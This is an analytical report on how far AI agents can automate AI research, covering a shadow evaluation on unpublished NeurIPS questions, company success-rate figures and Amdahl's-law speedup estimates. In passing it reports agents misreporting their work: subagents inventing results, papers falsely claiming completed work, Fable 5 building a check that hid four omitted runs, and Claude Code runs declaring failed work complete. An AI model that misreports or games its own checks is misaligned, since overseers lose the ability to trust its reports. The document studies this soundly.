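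Most decisions about the design of an AI system cannot be checked by proof. No theorem guarantees that a new attention mechanism will preserve multi-hop reasoning in a model nobody has trained. Researchers can find out by experiment, but the result may not hold over time, whereas a proof remains valid and other projects can build on it without repeating the work.

Someone also has to state what counts as success. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement that experts had examined for years, and Mathlib already contained a formal version. The first formal statement for Yang–Mills theory was too weak, and five experts had to work out what was missing. Douglas and colleagues spent early November checking that the definitions matched those in standard use. AI researchers face the same difficulty whenever they choose benchmarks. The hybrid model passed MiniMax's early tests, but those tests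 were too weak to show that it was as good as full attention.

Language models can partly make up for the lack of a formal checker by criticising arguments written in ordinary prose. On the day that Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems that they had used AI models to find. A model that can find gaps in 940 pages of number theory may well find gaps in the case for a new architecture, but a case without logical errors can still be wrong about what will happen in training.

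Mathematics also differs from system design in how its parts fit together. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that proof checkers let people break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them with confidence. This works because the rest of a proof depends only on the statement of a lemma (a smaller theorem used along the way), not its proof, so lemmas fully achieve Parnas's information hiding. If someone changes a definition, proofs that rely on it may fail, but the checker finds every failure at once.

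The parts of an AI system do not combine as safely as lemmas do. No checker showed the agents that built VibeTensor that its parts would run slowly together. Finding a long proof takes foresight, because the prover has to guess which lemmas will lead to the theorem. But a useless lemma only wastes the effort of proving it, while a badly chosen component can damage parts of a system that worked before. The proofs of 2026 are therefore much better evidence that models can reason with abstractions than that they can foresee how a choice will affect many parts of a system.

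## Agents given the questions of two unpublished papers

Most AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Researchers have to decide for themselves what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an approach. Many tests of automated research leave out these decisions by giving agents a score to raise, as Anthropic did in its project on weak supervision. Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that includes them. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that AI researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published. Those researchers then graded what the agents wrote. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the original study's question without seeing the study.

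### AI-written papers in peer review

An older test is to submit AI-written papers for blind peer review, in which the reviewers don't know who the authors are. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI sent three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

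An acceptance is weak evidence that a system reliably produces good research, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of three papers has a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but other developers may not.

Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Automating the reviews doesn't solve this. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people and 50% for guessing.

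In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months on the same question, so they can judge the work in much more detail than a busy reviewer could. The design also guards against memorised answers, because unpublished findings can't have been in the agent's training data. The agent may search the web, but it can't look them up there either.

### The questions and the budget

The first question was whether researchers can treat a language model's personality traits as positions in a "trait space" and control them by changing the model's parameters. It came from a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute.

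The second came from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto. It concerned TabPFN and similar models for tables of data. Such a model receives rows with known labels, such as past patients and their diagnoses, along with new rows, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm had to work without the true labels and use something specific to this kind of model, such as its internal activity.

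The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits, and a computer with web access. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and could delegate work to subagents. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a NeurIPS referee would. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

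### The grades

Africa and Nguyen both rejected the papers and were confident in doing so.

| Criterion | Paper on personality traits | Paper on tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The work itself scored highest for originality, so a simple lack of ideas can't explain the result. Both reviewers also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Africa was interested in the finding that a model trained to imitate the style of harmful answers did not behave harmfully in general.

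The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People supplied credentials, patched a bug in OpenClaw, granted the extra day and asked for a more readable final draft. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught it.

### The tabular run

The agent considered six approaches to the alarm, including signals from the model's attention to the labelled rows and from its gradients. It ruled out all six within 14 hours, mostly using real tables with artificial shifts applied. More than 100 hours remained, but the agent decided to write a negative paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind was possible. It settled on this conclusion about 40 hours earlier than its own plan allowed.

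The agent spent the rest of the run supporting that conclusion. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It then revised the draft through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a "Weak Reject". A test on a second tabular model seemed to overturn the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. After the team granted the extra day, it submitted a final draft two hours before the new deadline. That draft had received another "Weak Reject", and 59% of the agent's model budget was unspent.

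The paper made two negative claims. One was that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the inputs look the same. This is true, but it follows directly from the task, because the alarm never receives the new labels. If only the labels change, the data it receives stays the same.

The other claim was that when the inputs do change, the model's internal signals offer no advantage over its outputs. Nguyen objected that concluding this from a few failed signals was "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the individual results were probably right, and the mistake was generalising from them.

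A rough calculation shows how little the agent could conclude from six failures. Suppose a share *w* of all possible approaches work and the agent picked six at random. All six would fail with probability (1 − *w*)⁶, which is 26% even if one approach in five works. By the usual 5% standard, six failures would rule out only that more than 39% of approaches work. The actual evidence was weaker still, because the agent's six were not a random sample and weak tests may have missed an approach that worked.

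Proving that something is impossible requires an argument that covers every case. The argument for the first claim does this because it depends only on what any alarm can observe. To prove the second claim, the agent would have needed a general description of what internal signals can reveal, and then a reason why none of them could help. Finding such a description is the part of deep reasoning that involves abstraction.

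The agent also proposed an alternative alarm based only on the model's outputs. On artificial shifts, the alarm beat two established methods, scoring 0.76 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect alarm gets 1. On real shifts, it scored only 0.60. Nguyen thought earlier researchers had published essentially the same method.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five causes of failure. The last column of the table relates these causes to the abilities discussed so far.

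| Failure mode | Example | Main ability involved |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what good research requires | Drawing broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data | Deep reasoning and research taste |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | Adding caveats instead of redesigning a weak experiment | Deep reasoning |
| Ineffective backtracking | Never restarting the tabular project after the first 14 hours | Open-ended planning, with some deep reasoning |
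| Poor awareness of resources | Leaving more than half of the model budget unspent | Budgeting |
| Instruction drift | Exceeding the nine-page limit in both papers | Memory and following instructions |

Choosing the data was partly a matter of taste, but it also required foresight, because the data limited what the results could show. In the project on personality traits, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. Africa pointed out that this might be circular, since the training could raise the score just by changing the models' choice of words. This is a cross-cutting consequence, because the way the agent trained the models made its measurement unreliable.

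Redesigning an experiment requires the same ability, because the researcher has to work out which earlier choice caused the weakness. The agents mostly narrowed their claims until the evidence supported them. Africa wrote that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Backtracking is harder to classify. The agents could have started subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and the tabular agent had plenty of time. But they had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have made a negative paper more attractive. By contrast, the agent studying personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but stopped too early, after five hours, because the first method gave some positive results.

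Fixing the last two failures does not require deep reasoning. The agents could check their budgets at any time, but they seemed to have little sense of how much they could do in an hour. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them, probably because the scaffold had condensed the earlier part of the record.

Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, thinks a scaffold with tighter constraints would easily solve some of the problems, according to *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. This is convincing for budgets and page limits. The team had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing but let a subagent waive the rule, which a stricter scaffold could have enforced. It is less clear that a stricter scaffold could have stopped the agent from treating six failures as proof of impossibility, since the agents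 already had several critics.

### What the AI reviewers noticed

The AI reviews contained many of the experts' main objections. On the tabular paper, the agent's own reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. On the other paper, the reviewer called the chosen traits "hand-picked", as Africa did.

However, the reviews listed these objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The experts could tell which flaws undermined the whole paper. This requires working out how much of the paper depends on each flawed choice, which again takes deep reasoning. The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

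If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal for open-ended work. The study can't show whether they can. The agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting either of the agent's papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fairer test would have the reviewer judge the human teams' papers too.

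### Forecasts, a second model and more reasoning

Before seeing the results, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. The median forecast gave a paper a 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, and one coauthor put the chance at 95%. If each paper had a 30% chance and the outcomes were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the median forecast. The coauthors were much too pessimistic about engineering, as nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

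To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The team judged that most of them recurred. The new agent made no novel contribution and didn't run large enough experiments, although it found a real dataset with a natural shift. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

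The team had also run both projects with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off. Those papers were worse, with shallow literature reviews and barely readable prose, and the team did not send them to the original authors. With reasoning at the second-highest setting, the literature reviews and writing improved, but the same failure modes remained, and the agents still failed to rethink the project even though they could write much longer chains of thought. The team revised the scaffold between the two sets of runs, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the reasoning.

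### Reasons for caution

Two papers are a very small sample, and both questions required new methods. The agents might do better on more routine questions. The original researchers also spent months on their projects and used far more GPU time than the agents did, although neither of the agents' main runs used up its budget.

The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already chosen approaches of their own. These facts could have lowered the marks, but they are unlikely to explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers had no rival approach to defend and made many of the same criticisms. Readers can't fully check the tabular run because the team withheld the detailed logs, as the original paper was still private when the study appeared.

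The core team says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay on the study, the two senior members say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. Some coauthors already disagree about why the agents failed. The paper describes a lack of creativity and judgment, while some coauthors see faulty logic or "epistemic lock-in", where the agents could not let go of an early conclusion. The tabular run fits either explanation, and two runs can't settle which is right. The answer affects the remedy, because if an agent is locked in, handing its work to a fresh copy might help.

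The study also didn't test the strongest models of the time. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, and the team could not get access to an unrestricted version.

### Newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar task. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good one would have to meet. Most of the follow-ups were in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and only a few were about machine learning. Nine agents, which could see the conditions, wrote 135 papers, and no paper met every condition.

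Missing one condition is enough to fail, so that result sounds worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the conditions specific to each project. If a project had 20 independent conditions, an agent with that success rate would meet all of them only 3% of the time. The individual results show more of the difference between models.

| Model | Project-specific conditions met | Papers that passed every integrity check (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions (of 15) | Papers that falsely claimed completed work (of 15) |
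|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its own scores. Even so, Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluation, so repeating that evaluation with current models would probably give better results. Opus 4.8 also looks less honest here than in the shadow evaluation, where the logs showed no attempt to mislead. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues count any mismatch between paper and code, even a careless one, as a failure of integrity. The main agents in the shadow evaluation also had instructions to double-check their subagents' work.

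The backtracking problem persisted. In 34 of 64 audited runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and then wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for one materials problem missed the target for learning from less data and did worse on all three materials it had not trained on. After trying hard to improve the method, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the paper instead of trying another approach.

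In 58 of the 64 runs, agents were also too lenient when they checked their own work. Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished. A check based on the original plan would have caught the omission. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding, where 641 of 849 failed runs with ten models ended with a message that the work was complete.

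Agents do better when a project has a fixed measure of success. Google's ScientistTwo (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026) beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, by 25.2% on average. Its papers also scored higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, but those scores came from AI reviewers, including the Stanford tool that had overrated the agents in the shadow evaluation.

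Two years after Owen's interviews, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Even with a fixed measure of performance and thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement. This is only one target, and perhaps an unusually hard one, but it suggests that the lack of an automatic test was not the only obstacle in the shadow evaluation.

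Choosing the question is also difficult, and people did that in the shadow evaluation. In *rTaste* (2026), AI judges rated about three in five of the small experiments proposed by four larger models as sound, valuable and new, but the models were worse at assessing their own proposals. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

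*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by agents that chose their own questions. Two AI models wrote 20 reviews of these papers, giving high marks for correctness and low marks for novelty. Neither model clearly recommended any of the papers for a main conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model judged that the main answer was partly predictable from the experiment's design. Researchers who noticed this beforehand could have used their computation on a question with a less certain answer.

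## Research delegated to agents inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies usually give an agent one piece of a project at a time, and rarely a whole paper. They choose the direction themselves and step in when the work goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how often this succeeds. The figures cover far more real work than a benchmark can, and they help in judging whether, and how much, deep reasoning limits the speed of AI research.

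### OpenAI's success rates

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. By October, they ran for 5.7 days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

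Running time shows only how busy the agents were. To estimate how often they succeeded, OpenAI grouped tasks by the time a person would need and had an AI classifier look for evidence of how each task had turned out. A second report followed in November, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

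| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that needed even one correction does not count towards these percentages, although it may still have saved the researcher hours. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

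The September figures also left out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably removed many of the tasks that need deep reasoning. A fix to a crashing script can be checked on the next run, but if a researcher asks an agent whether a new architecture is worth a larger training run, the record may not show for months whether the agent was right.

OpenAI warned that the trend is hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. For example, if agents could do 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones and never improved, their overall success rate would still have risen from 23% to 46% had routine tasks grown from 22% of the delegated work in March to 60% in October. But OpenAI found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and if the tasks within each band also got harder, the figures understate the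 agents' improvement.

Success falls more slowly with task length than it would if agents ran the same risk of failing in every three-hour stretch. If tasks typically take 3 hours in the first band and 6 in the second, a constant risk would reduce October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks to 0.46², or 21%, on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. In March it was 13%, compared with 5% from the same calculation. Perhaps some tasks suit agents from beginning to end, or researchers choose more carefully when they delegate long ones.

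Anthropic sorts its tasks by how open-ended they are instead of by length, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what an answer would look like, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted only clear successes that needed no corrections. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, which took about two hours instead of two to three days. The task was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but Claude could test each possible cause immediately, which someone designing a system that doesn't exist yet cannot do.

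### What the researchers complained about

The people who delegate this work are less satisfied than one might expect from the success rates. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. The Decoder describes a similar weakness in case studies of agents that modernised scientific software. Across the case studies, agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct, even though one agent-written program for genome data did in 27 seconds what an established tool did in 1,610, and its output was more accurate on most measures.

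An Anthropic employee described a different problem. On some days everything breaks for no apparent reason, and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 had predicted something like this. They doubted that a person could interpret results without having worked through the implementation. This is one employee's experience, and Anthropic's staff also describe days when everything works. But if the problem is common, delegation may weaken the deep reasoning that people are supposed to supply.

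### Where the gaps lie

A single success rate hides large differences between kinds of work. Epoch AI's June 2026 taxonomy of over sixty research tasks offers a way to separate them. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of American jobs whose entry for computer scientists is too vague for this purpose, with tasks such as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the halves at very different times. It divided tasks that involve taste especially finely because people disagree about them.

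The taxonomy has six phases. The table compares all of them except the sixth, communicating results, with what OpenAI has found about its own agents.

| Phase | Work it covers | Findings at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | High-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra |
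| Build | Code and datasets | Agents succeed at 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware | Agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Interviewees criticise agents' research judgment |

In its September report, OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents wrote by phase. In January, most were research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though, because a page of instructions can direct months of work. Plans would be a tiny share of the output even if agents wrote all of them. OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale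 up a system, which is better evidence that agents don't write all the plans.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. The growth in technical help reduced attendance during 2026 and led one team to stop holding them. This fits what Owen's participants expected of engineering work.

The 25% for inference and serving code fits their forecast less well, because writing that code is engineering. The code runs a finished model for its users, and it has to work with the cache, the hardware and the demands of many users at once. DeepSeek's engineers ran into these dependencies when their new attention mechanism broke PagedAttention's assumptions. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly means watching for signs of trouble that people have seen before. Deep reasoning may therefore explain part of the gap between 25% and 79%. But OpenAI's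 two figures cover tasks of all lengths, and the serving tasks may have been longer, or the researchers may have expected more of the code.

Anthropic has rated its own research on Epoch's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works alone). The Chinese outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate Claude rated each type. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90%, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone.

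The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, so a ten-minute decision that determines the next three months of work hardly affects it. At level 4, where AI "leads", a person still supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. The jump from 1% to 26% may look more abrupt than the underlying change, because an improvement that moves many tasks just past the threshold between levels 3 and 4 raises the index a lot.

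### Anthropic's project on weak supervision

The most complete piece of research that Anthropic has handed to agents concerned a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model train a stronger one. The question is how much of the strong model's ability survives the weak model's mistakes. The floor is the score the weak supervisor would get by itself, and the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. The measure of success is

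share of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents closed 97%. For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again.

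The agents also had far more time. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people work about 80 in an ordinary week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent gets further than a researcher in the same number of hours. Agents can still do a great deal of this work cheaply, since the computation cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which was more important than the little time it took would suggest. After every experiment, the agents could use the score to see whether they were getting closer to the goal. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no comparable measure of progress.

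The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Tricks that depend on the particular models and data can raise a score measured on one small setup. To choose methods that would work at full scale, the agents would have had to predict what changes with scale, but they were not scored on this. MiniMax had the same problem with its hybrid attention. A method invented by people might also have failed to transfer, so the failure does not show a weakness specific to AI. It does suggest that the 97% measures how well agents search when someone else has decided what counts as success.

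### How much the remaining work matters

If agents take over most of the work but not the deep reasoning, Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of how fast research could go. Let *f* be the share of the original time that agents can speed up, and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. The whole then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 90% of the work runs ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, a 5.3-fold speedup. The 10% that runs at its old speed then takes more than half of the total time.

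| Share of work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle row, making the agents another ten times faster increases the overall speed by less than a factor of two. Human code review at Anthropic is already a bottleneck of this kind.

Anthropic's figures on code also show the limits of such calculations. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding can raise the output of code only so far if the other parts of the job are a strict bottleneck. If coding had taken half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code still needed the same planning and review, even instant coding would only have doubled the output. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at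 least seven-eighths of the time. More likely, the engineers now spend less effort on each change, or write code that needs less thought. Anthropic says that some of the new work, such as long-postponed clean-ups, would not otherwise have been done, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader of Kwa's analysis reported that a team working on software products could test more ideas, but found good ones about as often as before.

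A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

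METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this part. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that deep reasoning already holds research back severely, but it is much weaker evidence against a later limit. If agents could speed up 90% of the work, making that portion 2.1 times as fast would make research as a whole 1.9 times as fast, still far below the maximum of 10 times. METR's estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it could miss a growing shortage of abilities that such tasks don't require.

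### What Amdahl's law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of jobs, but in research one decision can determine whether the rest of the work was worth doing. Suppose a team tries designs one at a time until one succeeds, each attempt takes 30 days, and half of the designs are sound. The team needs two attempts on average, or 60 days. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, each attempt takes 5.7 days and the team finishes in an average of 11.4 days, which is the 5.3-fold speedup that Amdahl's law predicts.

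If the faster pace makes the team careless and only a quarter of its designs are sound, it needs four attempts, or 22.8 days, and loses half of the gain. But the team could instead use the time saved to run small pilot experiments that weed out bad designs. If that made three-quarters of the designs sound, the team would finish in 7.6 days, nearly eight times as fast as before. So a change in the quality of decisions can matter as much as a large change in the agents' speed.

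The example assumes that the team can recognize a bad design by the end of each attempt. When a flaw appears only after other work depends on the design, as with Parnas's flowchart program, the team has to redo that work too. Agents make the redoing quicker, so poor foresight wastes less working time.

Agents don't reduce the extra computing power that failed attempts use. A training run needs the same number of GPU hours whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so a team that needs four attempts instead of two uses twice as much computing power. From outside, this would look like a shortage of GPUs, even though better predictions would have made half of the runs unnecessary. Too little judgment and too little computing power, which people usually treat as competing explanations, are therefore partly the same problem.

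Computing power appears to be scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the GPU time allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models quickly offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff, but only 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that respondents would rather lose a share of their staff than the same share of their computing power.

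### Whether judgment sets the limit

Anthropic has made the fullest case that research can speed up greatly without better judgment from AI. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at most of that. It also argues that even if Claude never acquires research taste, a person who spends nearly all their time choosing directions can steer much more work than before.

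MiniMax's route to sparse attention supports part of this. But it can be hard to "see what breaks", and the company was late to notice the damage from its earlier hybrid. Incremental work still takes deep reasoning when a small change can cause damage that nobody is checking for.

Others, including several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, think the limit is judgment. Two of the interviewees thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, and Anthropic's experience fits that view. Its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so more ideas would not help it much without a way to choose between them.

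Amdahl's law, also cited in the account of the Georgetown workshop, can't show which ability will limit the pace of research or how much of the work remains unautomated. The success rate for serving code suggests that some of the remaining work is on the low rungs of the workshop's ladder of automation, though the ladder could give the impression that it is all at the top, with strategy and leadership.

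Those who think computing power sets the limit disagree mainly about how much more productive researchers must become to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Its median researcher had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which implies a required gain of about 40 times. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research calls this far too high and guesses that a speed-up of about five times would be enough. It also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eight times.

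Amdahl's law shows what divides them. If *f* is the part of progress that depends on the speed of people's work, and everything else stays as slow as before, each estimate implies a value of *f*:

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour needed to double progress | Implied *f* | Gain if labour were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 63% | 2.7 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 57% | 2.3 |
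| Anthropic | 40 | 51% | 2.05 |

The disagreement between 5 and 40 comes down to whether labour accounts for a little more than half of progress or nearly two-thirds. This calculation is crude, because none of the estimates comes from such a simple formula. It assumes that faster researchers can't make better use of the same GPUs, but good foresight would let them do that. METR's later estimate of 1.9 supports the lower figures, since Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have become 40 times as fast by October.

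All of this assumes that AI's judgment does not improve. Anthropic suspects that models will acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. It cites Claude's improving choice of next steps, though its test started from points where the researcher had gone wrong. OpenAI's interviews offer a more direct sign. People came up with the ideas its researchers discussed for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but Codex contributed to key insights behind the model that followed two months later. One of those researchers had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.
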